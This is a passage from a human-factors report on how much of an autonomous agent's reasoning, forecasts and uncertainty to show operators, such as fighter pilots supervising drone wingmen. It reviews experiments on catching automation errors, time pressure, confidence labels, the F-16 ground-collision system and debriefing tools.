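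The designer still has to decide which assumptions to display. A route planner may rely on dozens of assumptions, including those about the wind, the fuel flow and the accuracy of its map, and nearly all of them will be harmless. One way to choose is to rerun the planner with each assumption changed. If a plausible change in the wind doesn't change the recommended route, the display can omit the wind. If the larger radar would lead to a different route, the pilot needs to see that assumption. This test takes computing time, but it gives the pilot less to read and would remove many of the routine warnings that could make an uncertainty display tiresome.

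Such a test cannot cover a fact that the planner has no reason to question. In the IMPACT task, an update from the commander could invalidate a plan even if every uncertainty on the screen turned out well. If a wingman's receiver reports a radar that isn't there, and the planner treats the receiver's reports as certain, the display may warn that the radar's type is unknown but not that the radar might not exist. The pilot could then spend several seconds considering the radar's range and approve an unnecessary detour.

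## Checking whether operators catch the agent's mistakes

In the IMPACT task, the supporting information was accurate even when the agent recommended the wrong plan. A wingman with a faulty receiver would display wrong information and the reasoning based on it. Psychologists at the University of Western Australia have studied this harder case in a series of experiments. With fuller displays, people usually accepted more good advice, but they did not reject more bad advice.

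### Two hundred missions with a fallible adviser

In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft had 131 students complete 200 missions each. In each mission, the student had up to 25 seconds to pick the better of two uncrewed vehicles for reaching a search area. The vehicles differed in how long they would take, how easily someone could discover them and how much fuel they would burn. The weights of these measures changed from mission to mission. For example, one might count for 80 per cent and the others for 10 per cent each. Symbols on the map marked conditions such as rain, and the student had to add or subtract a symbol's effect only if it lay on a vehicle's path.

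A decision aid called the Recommender made the same calculations and named one vehicle as plan A. It was wrong in a quarter of the missions because it missed a condition on the path or miscalculated its effect. The students knew it was "only reasonably reliable", and they learned after each mission whether it had been right.

The plain display showed how heavily the Recommender weighted each measure. The fuller display also showed which vehicle the Recommender rated better on each measure. Its bar graphs showed which conditions the Recommender had counted and how much it had added or subtracted for each. A student could find a mistake by comparing the graphs with the map. For example, if the Recommender had missed the rain, the bar would have no rain symbol above it.

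Each student used each display for 100 missions. About half of them also saw a label giving the Recommender's confidence in its advice.

| | Plain, no label | Fuller, no label | Plain, with label | Fuller, with label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 85% | 91% | 87% | 91% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 72% | 73% | 72% | 73% |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 1.79 | 2.18 | 1.83 | 2.13 |
| Acceptance bias, c | −0.23 | −0.40 | −0.27 | −0.39 |
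| Time for a correct decision | 11.9 s | 10.7 s | 11.4 s | 10.7 s |
| Rated workload (1 to 10) | 4.6 | 4.3 | 4.5 | 4.2 |

With the fuller display, students accepted three to five more of the 75 right recommendations in each block. They caught about 18 of the 25 wrong ones with either display. Their sensitivity rose because they accepted more good advice, and their tendency to agree also rose. Their workload fell, and they made correct decisions faster, though the time saved was not statistically significant among students who saw the labels.

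The students had first practised 20 missions without the Recommender, and they picked the right vehicle about 83 per cent of the time. With the plain display, they did only slightly better when the advice was right, and about eleven percentage points worse when it was wrong. The comparison is rough, because practice came first and the missions where the Recommender was wrong may also have been harder for people. Still, across all missions, students with the plain display chose correctly 82 or 83 per cent of the time, no more often than they had without the Recommender. The fuller display raised this to about 87 per cent.

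### When agreeing more is the right thing to do

The researchers warn designers that a fuller display may lead people to over-rely on wrong advice. But a person who wants to make as many right choices as possible should lean towards an adviser that is right three times in four. Signal detection theory gives the best amount of lean:

c = ln[(share of advice that is wrong × harm of accepting it) ÷ (share that is right × harm of rejecting it)] ÷ d′

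If the two mistakes are equally harmful and the adviser is right 75 per cent of the time, the best c is about −0.6 at the sensitivity students had with the plain display and −0.5 at the sensitivity they had with the fuller one. Without labels, students' actual values were −0.23 and −0.40. By this measure, students with the plain display were too sceptical, and the fuller display brought them closer to the best value.

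The answer changes if accepting a bad plan does more damage than rejecting a good one. At three times the damage, the fraction in the formula equals 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the pilot should not lean towards agreeing. Beyond that point, the pilot should lean towards refusing. For a wingman that is right 99 times in 100, the damage would have to be 99 times as great before the pilot should stop leaning towards agreeing. A pilot who scores well on total accuracy with such an agent may therefore be accepting nearly all of its bad plans.

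### Labels for confidence

Each recommendation was labelled "highly confident" or "somewhat confident", and the students learned that these meant 90 and 60 per cent chances of being correct. The labels were accurate. In every 100 recommendations, 5 of the 50 highly confident ones were wrong, compared with 20 of the 50 somewhat confident ones.

Students used the Recommender's confidence labels. When its advice was labelled highly confident, they accepted 91 per cent of the right advice and rejected 64 per cent of the wrong advice. When it was labelled only somewhat confident, they accepted 87 per cent and rejected 74 per cent. They also decided half a second to a second faster on highly confident advice. The labels changed how willing students were to agree, but their sensitivity, or ability to tell good advice from bad, was about the same under both labels. Over a whole block the two shifts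 cancelled out, and students with labels scored no better than students without them.

The researchers found no sign that the labels and the fuller display helped more together than separately. They had hoped for this added benefit because students who saw "somewhat confident" might check the graphs when checking was most worthwhile.

One reason may be that even the low label meant the adviser was right 60 per cent of the time. That is better than chance, so the label never justified rejecting a plan unread. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* compares its results with McGuirl and Sarter's 2006 study of pilots dealing with ice in flight, where the contrast was starker. The pilots' aid was right 89 per cent of the time when its confidence was high and only 25 per cent when it was low. Pilots who saw its current confidence followed wrong advice less often than pilots who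 knew only its overall reliability. A common strategy was to reject all low-confidence advice. This was usually the correct choice, but it also meant rejecting the quarter of that advice that was right.

Several experiments with students also found no benefit. Bartlett and McCarley asked people to judge whether an image had more blue or orange dots, and the result was the same whether the aid gave its certainty as a rating, odds or a percentage. *Transparent systems, opaque results* found that adding the aid's confidence to its recommendations in a collision-avoidance task did not improve trust, compliance or performance.

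In experiments by Wiczorek and Manzey, where people had another task to do at the same time, graded alarms did better than on-off alarms. Tatasciore and colleagues suggest that a confidence label matters more to someone with little time to check, which describes a fighter pilot better than a student with one task and 25 seconds.

Their own experiment suggests how a busy pilot might use a confidence label. Accepting every highly confident recommendation unread would have given the right choice 90 per cent of the time. Students who spent about ten seconds on each one did no better overall, choosing correctly about 86 per cent of the time with the plain display and 90 per cent with the fuller one. With somewhat confident recommendations, the same effort raised the score from 60 per cent to more than 80. If the stakes are low, a pilot could therefore accept the highly confident recommendations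 unread and spend the time on the others. The pilot would then miss the errors that students caught among the highly confident recommendations, three in every five, which matters more when the stakes are high.

It also assumes that the label is accurate. The researchers assigned the labels to match the Recommender's record. A real agent calculates its confidence from what it has detected, so it may be highly confident because it has missed a condition entirely.

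### Changing the adviser, the stakes and the pressure

Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023), in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, used a similar task to test whether the adviser's reliability makes a difference. Their 193 participants worked with an automated adviser, the Recommender, that was either 65 or 90 per cent reliable. The instructions described it as "only reasonably reliable" or "highly reliable" without giving the exact figure. Both displays showed the Recommender's final scores for each vehicle, and the more detailed one also showed the arithmetic behind them.

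Participants also had to say whether the Recommender's information was accurate, and accepting good advice counted as a hit only if they got this right. The fuller display raised the hit rate from 88 to 94 per cent and cut the time for a correct decision from 18 to 13.5 seconds. With the less detailed display, participants made poorer use of good advice from the weaker adviser than from the better one, but with the fuller display they used both about equally well.

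When the adviser was more reliable, the fuller display did not help people catch its errors. People with the fuller display rejected 65 per cent of its wrong recommendations, about the same as the 67 per cent rejected by people with the less detailed display. Among people with the fuller display, those with the less reliable adviser rejected more of its wrong recommendations, 76 per cent. Gegoff and colleagues suspect that people checked less carefully once they learned that the adviser was usually right. The evidence for the drop from 76 to 65 per cent is not strong. Each person with the more reliable adviser saw at most 12 wrong recommendations, and a test of whether reliability mattered more with one display than with the other was not significant.

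In a 2021 study by Bhaskara and colleagues, a fuller display made people agree with advice more often, catch fewer errors and distinguish less well between good and bad advice, according to the summary in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*. In Loft and colleagues' task with the penalised calculator, the fuller display reduced checking without improving accuracy. Money had more effect than the display did. When a mistake would be expensive, people checked more and rejected more wrong advice, although they also found those missions more demanding. A later experiment in *Adaptable Automation Transparency* used a similar incentive and found no effect on accuracy, so higher stakes may not reliably make people careful.

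In 2023, Tatasciore, Bowden and Loft gave people a second task. The fuller display again improved sensitivity, mainly by increasing the acceptance of good advice, but it did not undo the harm caused by the second task. Tatasciore and Loft, in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, found the same tendency to agree with the advice when they varied the time available.

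*Adaptable Automation Transparency* pools six of the group's experiments, giving more weight to those with more precise results. On average, the fuller display improved the acceptance of right advice, sensitivity, speed, workload and trust. It also increased the bias towards agreeing, and it did not change how often operators rejected wrong advice. All four of the earlier experiments in the pool found better sensitivity, so the pool cannot include the 2021 experiment, which found worse sensitivity. The average therefore favours fuller displays somewhat more than an average of all the Australian experiments would. Adding the 2021 experiment would be unlikely to improve the result for rejecting wrong advice, since the rejection rate fell in that experiment.

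### Why the errors get through

People may assume an agent is competent because its display is detailed, even if the arithmetic shown is wrong. Trust rose with the fuller display in the 2024 experiment but not in the 2023 experiment on reliability, where people still accepted more good advice.

Greater deference alone can't explain the numbers either, because a more deferential student would accept more advice, whether right or wrong. If the students without labels had only become more willing to agree, accepting 91 per cent of right advice instead of 85 would have lowered their catch rate from 72 per cent to about 61. It was 73. If only their judgement had improved, by as much as their sensitivity rose, they would have accepted about 89 per cent of the right advice and caught about 77 per cent of the errors. The pattern fits a mixture of better judgement and greater willingness to agree,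 whose effects cancelled out when the advice was wrong. Bhaskara and colleagues' 2021 result would fit a display that increased agreement without improving judgement.

Trust questionnaires are not a good way to settle this. *Transparent systems, opaque results* found only low correlations between how much people trusted an aid and how often they followed it, and cites a meta-analysis by Patton and Wickens that found no significant correlation across people. A better test would be to add filler to a plain display. If people then agreed more with the Recommender, they would be responding to the look of the screen.

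Another explanation is that people read the extra information too shallowly because the recommendation has already given them an answer. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deciphering Automation Transparency*. They gave 142 students no extra information, a moderate amount or a lot, and each student did 60 missions with recommendations and 60 without. Students who had the extra information, which was shown in graphs, also judged whether it was accurate. They were worse at this when a recommendation accompanied the graphs, which suggests that the recommendation made them look less closely.

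Students still chose better and faster with a recommendation, which is a reason to keep it. The extra information improved their choices significantly only when a recommendation came with it. Without one, they examined the graphs more carefully, but this did not lead to better decisions.

Reminding people to check has not worked so far. In *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025), the system told participants to take their time and check the display carefully whenever their trust was inappropriate, but their accuracy did not improve. Perhaps they still did not look, or they looked and did not understand what they saw. Gegoff and colleagues note that researchers can't tell which from people's choices, and propose tracking people's eyes or covering the information until people ask for it.

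The display's design may also hide the errors. When the Recommender missed the rain, the only sign on the graph was a missing symbol. The score was wrong, the table could rate the wrong vehicle as better, and a green border could surround the wrong bar. A student who looked only at the graphs would have seen consistent support for a bad choice, and looking longer would not have helped.

This could explain why the Australian results differ from Mercado and colleagues' IMPACT experiment, in which fuller displays did help people catch errors. IMPACT participants could check an accurate account of the agent's reasoning against messages that undercut its recommendation. People in the convoy experiment with the poorer map could check the stated reason in a similar way. In the Australian task, people had to notice that something was missing from a picture. The IMPACT participants also had more room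 to improve because they started from a lower catch rate.

If the explanation is right, software should make the comparison for the operator. The display could list every condition on the vehicle's path that the plan left out, such as "Rain on route: not included" or, for a wingman, "Radar reported by another aircraft: not included in this route". A designer could test this by comparing how many errors people catch with the list and how many they catch when a missing symbol is the only cue. The list would need a source other than the planner, because a planner that never received a report could not flag it as left out.

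### What the pooled studies disagree about

Reviews of the wider field are more favourable than the Australian catch rates suggest. The systematic review of 17 experiments by van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir found a general trend towards better awareness and performance, with no added workload, when people responded to an agent's proposals or supervised it. It also describes how much the results varied with the task, the kind of agent and the way the display presented the information. Bhaskara noted in 2017 that the highest level of transparency did not always give the best outcome.

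*Transparent systems, opaque results* reports that *Meta-analysis Qualifying and Quantifying the Benefits of Automation Transparency* (Sargent, Walters and Wickens, 2023) found a large benefit of transparency for accuracy and a medium one for speed. Transparency also improved awareness and made people depend more on the automation, according to the same summary. Rajabiyazdi's *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency* was much more cautious, finding that ten studies did not support the conclusion that transparency improves performance on average across comparable studies.

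That is different from finding that it has no effect. Suppose ten experiments show an average gain of 6 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 10 points across experiments. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the average effect would run from about −1 to +13, so an analyst could not rule out zero. With 25 experiments and the same average and spread, the interval would run from about +2 to +10, and the analyst would report a benefit. Two meta-analyses can therefore reach different conclusions even if the underlying effect is the same.

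They may also be averaging different things. In the 2024 experiment, the display had a large effect, by the usual statistical convention, on whether people accepted right advice, and no detectable effect on whether they rejected wrong advice. An analyst would record a large benefit using only the first result, and none using only the second. Total accuracy would fall in between, but closer to the first, because the Recommender was right three times as often as it was wrong. Sargent and colleagues report higher accuracy and more dependence, as one would expect if people often gain by following an agent that is usually right. That combination doesn't show how much of the gain came from catching mistakes.

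The experiments by Skraaning and Jamieson also differ in that licensed crews ran a simulated nuclear plant instead of choosing between two plans. In the two experiments that found a benefit, the displays showed automation attached to individual pieces of equipment. An interlock, for example, blocks an action until conditions are safe, and an operator who can't see it may not understand why a valve won't open. In the experiment that found no such benefit, software carried out the steps of whole procedures and had its own displays.

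However, something other than the kind of automation may have made the difference. Separate displays give a crew more places to look, and software that takes over a procedure changes what is left for the crew to do. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* similarly notes that introducing transparency into real workplaces can alter roles and teamwork in ways that a student choosing between two vehicles would not encounter.

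### Evidence from ship's navigators

*Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control* is more encouraging about professionals. In its study of 34 navigators, transparency affected awareness and performance but not workload. They saw realistic traffic situations handled by an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings. To create the transparency displays, van de Merwe first observed and interviewed 11 navigators to learn how they avoid collisions, then held design workshops with five.

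In that experiment, however, van de Merwe and colleagues asked navigators to interpret what the system showed them, not to accept or reject a long series of recommendations, a quarter of which were wrong. The results bear on whether a professional can understand an agent's plan, and they can't be compared with the 73 per cent of errors that students caught.

Professionals might also be better than students at catching errors. A navigator knows the collision rules and can often judge a manoeuvre without reading the system's reasons, and a fighter pilot may see from the map alone that a route is bad. But professionals might do worse, because someone who has watched a reliable system for months has had more time to get out of the habit of checking it than a student who started using it an hour ago. An experiment could test this by mixing a few wrong plans with many right ones and counting how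 many of the wrong ones professionals accept.

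## Fitting the display into a decision that takes seconds

Students in the Australian experiments usually had up to 25 seconds for each decision, and they still missed about a quarter of the agent's errors. A pilot will often have less time. In 2024, Tatasciore and Loft tested whether a display with more information makes up for having less time.

### Twenty-five seconds or twelve

Participants again chose between two uncrewed vehicles on the advice of an automated aid, with a plain or a fuller display, and had either 25 or 12 seconds to decide. With only 12 seconds, they used the advice less accurately and rated their workload higher. With the two time limits combined, the fuller display improved accuracy, and people trusted it more and found it more usable. But it did not reduce the harm from time pressure. It might have done so if it had made the advice less work to check.

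Twelve seconds is tight for this task. Students in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* had up to 25 seconds, and averaged 11.7 seconds for a correct decision with the plain display and 10.7 with the fuller one. If their individual averages followed a bell curve, about 45 per cent of them needed more than 12 seconds with the plain display and about 35 per cent with the fuller one. Working out the answer without any advice took them about 14 seconds in practice, so a person with 12 seconds usually can't check the aid by redoing its calculations.

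The fuller display and the shorter deadline may also have affected different mistakes. The same paper reports that the display helped in the time-pressure experiment mostly because people accepted more correct advice. *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025) reports that haste did harm in that experiment because people caught a smaller share of the aid's errors. If both descriptions are right, a hurried pilot with a good display would reject fewer sound proposals but would still approve bad ones that a pilot with more time would have stopped.

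Evidence from other tasks is mixed. A review by van de Merwe and colleagues found some support for the idea that transparency helps people start evasive manoeuvres sooner when an uncrewed aircraft meets a hazard. But in their own experiment, ship's navigators were slower when they saw the system's reasoning, and van de Merwe and colleagues warn developers to take care before applying transparency to time-critical work. In the same experiment, however, transparency kept heavy traffic from impairing the navigators' comprehension of the system's reasoning.

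### Under five seconds

Two jets flying head-on, each at 250 metres a second, close 6 kilometres in 12 seconds, and pilots in a close fight often have less time than that. No published experiment seems to have compared the SAT levels when participants had less than five seconds to decide. The most similar experiments set deadlines that short but did not vary the level of explanation given with the advice.

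Salatino and colleagues asked 36 cadets and officers at Belgium's Royal Military Academy to act as drone operators and decide whether to attack. They had either 15 or 4 seconds to decide, with or without a recommendation from an AI. In some scenarios the right choice was clear, and in others attacking would endanger civilians and holding back would endanger allied troops. The officers attacked in 96 per cent of the scenarios that clearly called for it, 2 per cent of those that clearly didn't, and 60 per cent of the dilemmas. The type of scenario was the only factor the researchers reported as affecting these choices.

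The deadline and the AI did affect how responsible people felt. On a scale from −100 to 100, the average rating was 75 without the AI and 69 with it, and 73 with 15 seconds to decide and 71 with 4. Salatino and colleagues take the lower ratings under time pressure as support for the idea that haste may lead to over-reliance. This is weak support, since a person can feel less responsible for a decision without deciding any differently. The dilemmas also had no agreed right answer, so the study couldn't measure how many of an AI's mistakes people would catch in 4 seconds.

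Rieger and Manzey (2020) used a task with right answers. People searched X-ray images of luggage, either alone or with a decision aid, in 9 or 4.5 seconds. The shorter limit made people working alone worse at telling dangerous bags from safe ones, but not people with a highly reliable aid. Those with the aid searched less of the image, which suggests they followed it without checking it thoroughly. The person and the aid together always did worse than the aid would have done alone.

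That result is less reassuring for a wingman than it looks. A pilot who has stopped checking the agent does no worse when rushed, as long as the agent is right, but the pilot is supervising in order to catch the agent's mistakes.

### A time budget for the radar detour

A designer can work out whether a pilot could read the display before the decision is due. The pilot needs time to notice the request, read each item, judge the request and respond, and the total must fit within the time available.

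In the radar example, the wingman would reach the edge of the radar's estimated 20-kilometre range in 80 seconds. It keeps flying towards the radar while it waits for approval, and if it starts the turn less than about 27 kilometres from the radar and heads for the same point to the south, its path will cut through the 20-kilometre circle. The pilot therefore has about 53 seconds to approve the proposed route before it stops being safe by the agent's own standard.

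A pilot flying a jet can't give all 53 seconds to one wingman. Suppose, for illustration, that the pilot can spare 10 seconds, that noticing, judging and responding take 3 of them, and that each item takes 1.2 seconds to read. The last column of the table instead uses an ordinary reading pace for prose, roughly four words a second, for the items as worded in the earlier example.

| What the pilot reads | Items | Total at 1.2 s per item | Total for the full wording |
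|---|---|---|---|
| All three levels, with uncertainty | 8 | 12.6 s | about 25 s |
| Levels 1 and 3, with uncertainty | 5 | 9.0 s | about 18 s |
| Level 1 only | 2 | 5.4 s | about 8.5 s |

At 1.2 seconds per item, the full display takes longer than the 10 seconds available, while the five-item version without the agent's reasons fits with a second to spare. That would support Chen and colleagues' suggestion that a hurried operator may manage with Levels 1 and 3. But the margin is thin, since at 1.5 seconds per item the shorter version would need 10.5 seconds.

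At four words a second, a pilot can read about five words in 1.2 seconds, but the eight items average 11 words. Only the two Level 1 items fit as full sentences. The designer would have to shorten the rest drastically, for example by cutting the forecast to "80 s late, 80 km unsearched", or draw them on the map. A line can show the proposed route, and a 25-kilometre circle around the radar, crossing that line, can show what happens if the radar is the larger type.

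The order of the items matters as much as their number. A pilot who reads the full display from the top has time for five items in 10 seconds. If the items follow the order of the SAT levels, these are the two about the action and the three about the reasons. The pilot would learn that the northern route crosses a no-fly zone but would not reach the warning about the larger radar, which is the item most likely to change the decision. Putting that warning directly after the proposal would make it one of the first three items, which take 6.6 seconds to read.

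A time budget like this leaves out the time that some items save pilots on checking, so a designer has to time people using the actual display while they are also flying. Each look away from the screen and back adds a little time, because the pilot has to find their place again.

### When the aircraft acts before anyone can read

When a decision must be made in less than a few seconds, the pilot has no time to read the display, however its items are arranged. For such cases, the F-16 has for years had an automatic ground-collision avoidance system, which compares the jet's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. If the path leads into the ground and the pilot has not reacted, the system rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about five times the force of gravity, then hands control back.

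The F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system does not pull up until roughly the last second and a half in which a recovery is still possible, because an earlier pull-up would interfere with pilots who are flying low on purpose. An F-16 diving at 30 degrees and 250 metres a second descends 125 metres every second, so a pilot who took four seconds to read an explanation would lose 500 metres in that time. The pilot may also be unconscious from the force of a turn.

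The pilot instead sees a pair of chevrons on the head-up display. They point at each other, move closer as the recovery approaches, and meet when the system takes over. In SAT terms, this forecast of when the system will act is a small part of Level 3. The chevrons don't show why, but the pilot hardly needs to be told, because the system only ever acts for one reason. A pilot who sees the chevrons closing can pull up first, so that the system doesn't have to intervene.

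*Trust Research in AFRL* (Lyons, 2021) summarises three years of Air Force surveys and interviews with F-16 pilots about this system, part of a study that ran from 2015 to 2018. The activation rate in the table is apparently the share of pilots who had experienced a recovery themselves.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots surveyed | 142 | 100 | 77 |
| Pilots interviewed | 168 | 131 | 103 |
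| Trust | Highly variable, moderate at best | Moderate to high | Very high and universal |
| Activation rate | About 10% | About 20% | About 34% |

In the first year, pilots knew little about the system, and early errors made them uncertain. Some units flew with it switched off. But pilots liked the chevrons from the start because they made the system predictable. Pilots also respected the test pilots who had worked on it, and its reputation greatly improved when it prevented a crash early on.

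By the second year, pilots trusted the system mainly because of its performance, and stories of saves had spread through the squadrons. The tipping point was a video of the system saving a student pilot. In the third year, the system was part of the pilot curriculum, and pilots were using the chevrons in strafing, where they dive at a target on the ground. They had also practised with a related function that lets a pilot trigger a recovery deliberately, which let them experience the manoeuvre without nearly crashing.

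The surveys can't separate these influences, because performance, training and experience all changed over the same three years and there was no comparison group without chevrons. A dramatic video would probably raise trust in a mediocre system too. In the second year, though, pilots grew more concerned about a new kind of nuisance problem even as their trust rose, which suggests they were judging the system and not just growing to like it. A fix for that problem was on the way by the third year.

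An autonomous wingman is a harder case than the ground-collision system because the pilot may never find out whether a wingman that broke hard left was evading a real missile, whereas everyone can see afterwards that the ground was there. A wingman also has many possible manoeuvres and many reasons for them, so one pair of symbols can't cover them all. Its display can still give advance warning of automatic action, as the ground-collision system's does. If a wingman will turn away from a radar unless the pilot objects, a shrinking bar can show how long the pilot has to object, and the pilot can learn on the ground what makes the bar appear.

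### Reasons the pilot learns before take-off

Scali and Macredie argue in *Shared Mental Models as A Way of Managing Transparency* that a complex environment limits how much an agent can usefully explain during the task. They propose that the human and agent rely on a shared understanding of the work. For a pilot, much of that understanding has to come from training and the briefing.

An experiment in *Transparent systems, opaque results* gives some support to explaining early. Seventy-two psychology students steered a simulated ship away from collisions with help from an aid that recommended the correct direction to turn in 28 of 32 cases. They had 8 seconds after each recommendation to pause the simulation and act. In a previous study with a similar aid, people had followed 89 per cent of its advice to turn right, which follows the rule of passing behind the other ship, but only 63 per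 cent of its advice to turn left, which breaks that rule. When they rejected the advice, they passed much closer to the other ship.

For the new experiment, the researchers added the rule to the aid's calculation and told students beforehand that the aid accounted for it. Students followed the advice more often and steered more safely than people in the previous study. They had nothing extra to read during the 8 seconds. However, the researchers changed the aid as well as the instructions and compared two separate studies, so we can't attribute all of the improvement to the explanation.

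The Air Force is still working out what its pilots should learn about CCAs. Major Greg Search, the first Air Force pilot to operate one, notes in *A Rulebook for Surprises* (2026) that Air Combat Command has drafted three volumes of operating manuals for them. But he finds no guidance anywhere that teaches an operator to judge whether an agent that does something surprising is "smart or broken". He wants an "agent manual" that would apply to every airframe running the same control software.

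Search proposes classifying tasks by how hard they are for the agent, which may have little to do with how hard they are for a person. An agent trained to support ground troops from a rectangular patrol area might adapt more easily to a different mission in a rectangle than to the same mission in another shape. If an enemy missile battery closed one corner of the area, a human pilot would barely notice the difference, while an agent might start cutting across the corner. Simulators could map how reliable the agent is at each task. A pilot who had studied the map would know to look more closely when the area changes shape, without the display having to explain why.

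The manual would also list the operator's attention among the conditions that make a task risky. Search gives the example of a pilot flying at top speed to intercept an enemy, who may be able to send a command only once every five minutes. A wingman at 250 metres a second flies 75 kilometres in those five minutes. Anything it might need to do along the way has to be settled before the pilot gets busy.

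Search's main advice is that operators should expect surprises and judge them on their merits, because an agent's value lies partly in finding solutions that a person would not. But judging them takes time. On the first live flight of the autonomy software in one of these aircraft, the agent only had to hold a height and speed inside an area on the map. It made an inappropriate turn, and Search commanded a pre-planned heading to reduce the risk of a mid-air collision. He also had an expert on call. A combat pilot without one would need the pre-planned heading even more. The manual should therefore also list the surprises that a pilot should stop before investigating.

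Search concedes that turning an agent's behaviour into probabilities won't be easy. Training data may not match combat, sensors may work less well on a real mission, and a bug in the latest software update can undo any amount of good training. A briefing based on last month's reliability figures could therefore mislead the pilot, so the figures would need to include the software version.

Pilot and agent can also settle some decisions in advance. *Aligning Human-Agent Teamwork Plans With Human Factors in Time-Critical Decision Making* (Neerincx, van der Mijn and Barnhoorn, 2026) recommends prepared routines, such as the plays used in IMPACT, and "work agreements" that fix how much an agent may do alone and what it reports. It also recommends giving people under pressure only as much information as they can attend to. The paper bases these guidelines on published research and two expert workshops,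 and does not test them in an experiment.

For the radar detour, an agreement might let the wingman go round an unidentified radar without asking if it stays at least 28 kilometres away and loses no more than three minutes. The wider route from the earlier example would qualify, since it passes about 29 kilometres from the radar and adds 2 minutes 24 seconds. The pilot would need only a short notice that the wingman is going round a radar and leaving 80 kilometres unsearched. Two such items take 5.4 seconds in the illustrative budget, and they can wait until the pilot has a moment. If no route met the terms, the wingman would have to ask, and the pilot would know from the request that something was unusual.

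An agreement can't help with a fault nobody thought of. If the receiver reports a radar that doesn't exist, the wingman will follow the terms and make a pointless detour, and the pilot will have less reason to investigate than without the agreement.

### Reasons the pilot learns after landing

Fighter pilots spend a long time after each mission working out why it went as it did. A CCA can't take part in that debrief, so MIT Lincoln Laboratory is building an AI tool to answer questions in its place. The tool, called ARCADE (Autonomous Reconnaissance and Combat Analysis Dialogue Engine), takes in the pre-mission plans and the data recorded in flight. Pilots can then question it as they would question another pilot.

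The idea grew out of an earlier project at the laboratory, SMMAAL, whose developers had learned from an MQ-9 Reaper drone unit how much crews depend on debriefing to improve their teamwork. Jeff Groll, a former fighter pilot on the ARCADE team, says pilots could find the same answers in the raw data, but the tool could save a lot of time because a debrief may raise dozens of questions. The laboratory has delivered a prototype to the Air Force's Experimental Operations Unit, which is trying it out. The laboratory hopes the tool will eventually be used across the service.

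ARCADE has the weaknesses of the language models it resembles. Andrew Heier, who leads the programme, says these include fabricated answers and bias, and that commercial models don't use the same language as Air Force pilots. His team says it has made progress on these problems but gives no figures for how often the answers are right. It is also risky for pilots to ask ARCADE questions such as "Why did you turn south?", as they are meant to. A human wingman would have at least some memory of the decision, whereas ARCADE has the flight data, in which a learned policy leaves no record of its reasons.

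After landing, there is time for checks that nobody can do in the 10 seconds before approving a detour. If ARCADE attributes the turn to a radar, the pilots can ask which receiver detected it and whether any other aircraft did. Engineers can also rerun the flight in simulation with the radar removed.

A debrief can also supply the feedback that pilots miss in flight. A pilot who approves a detour around a non-existent radar sees the wingman come back safely and may count that as a success for the agent. Only someone who compares the recordings afterwards will discover the mistake. The squadron can then warn pilots at the next briefing, for instance, that this version of the software sometimes reports a radar when the receiver picks up a reflection, so they know what to look for when the request appears.

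## Trying the display with pilots

Most experiments on showing an agent's reasons, forecasts and uncertainty used students. Only a few have varied how much a display revealed to pilots. One used Army aviators at a desktop simulator, another used helicopter crews, and two used airline pilots. Fighter pilots have also supervised simulated wingmen, but those trials varied something else, such as how often the agent was wrong.

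### A panel about the aviator's own workload

The Army trial reached the least favourable conclusion about transparency. Vogl and colleagues tested 24 aviators, who averaged about 2,590 flying hours. The aviators had to press a button when a warning light came on, retune a radio when they heard their callsign, hold a drifting circle on a target with a joystick, and keep two draining fuel tanks near a set level. Software could take over any of these tasks, so the trial concerns an assistant that shares the pilot's own work, not one that flies a separate aircraft or recommends plans.

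The software acted on an estimate of how hard the aviator was working. In a real cockpit, heart or eye sensors might provide this estimate, but their signals are still too noisy to rely on. Vogl and colleagues used a model that scored the workload of each of 192 task combinations. When the score rose above an upper limit, the software picked the task whose removal should help most. When the score fell below a lower limit, the software picked a task to give back.

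With the opaque display, aviators saw only a row of switches for the automation. The transparent display added a panel with a graph of their estimated workload over the last 10 seconds and the next 5. The panel also showed the limits at which the software would act, and its settings gave aviators some control over how the software made decisions.

In the SAT model, the limits count as a reason (Level 2) and the five-second projection as a small forecast (Level 3). Both concern the aviator's workload, which belongs under Lyons's human state model; the SAT model has no such heading. The panel didn't show how well the software was doing its tasks. The researchers had set the software to score about 80 per cent on most of them, slightly better than a novice. The simulation signalled some of the software's mistakes separately, for instance by playing static when it chose the wrong radio channel.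 The panel added controls as well as information, and the trial can't separate their effects.

The researchers combined each display with two kinds of handoff. In a voluntary handoff, a switch turned red to suggest giving a task to the software or green to suggest taking one back, and the pilot decided whether to do so. In a forced handoff, the software made the change and the pilot could not refuse. Every pilot completed a ten-minute run with each of the four combinations.

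Vogl and colleagues conclude that the transparent display raised workload (p = .002, η² = .35) and that the opaque one gave better comprehension and projection (p = .005, η² = .29). The η² values mean that display choice accounted for about a third of the variation in the workload composite and slightly less in the awareness composite, after allowing for differences between aviators. They recommend opaque displays with voluntary handoffs as the default for operations.

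Their averages support only part of this. The table gives the two task scores out of 100 and the awareness scores as a proportion of the maximum. It omits the minus signs from the scores that the researchers reversed.

| | Opaque, forced | Opaque, voluntary | Transparent, forced | Transparent, voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Warning-light task | 64 | 67 | 68 | 67 |
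| Radio task | 48 | 62 | 41 | 77 |
| Perception | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Comprehension | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Projection | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |

When the researchers tested the ten workload measures separately, only multitasking efficiency and the warning-light score differed reliably between the displays. Both were better with the transparent display, so the composite result (p = .002) is not evidence that the panel made the work harder.

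The same problem affects projection. The researchers built a formula that combines the awareness scores to tell which display a pilot had been using. Runs with the opaque display scored higher on this formula, which gives projection a negative weight. This is consistent with the averages, which indicate that pilots projected less well without the panel. But it is weak evidence for the panel, because one of the projection questions was only about when the next workload prompt was due.

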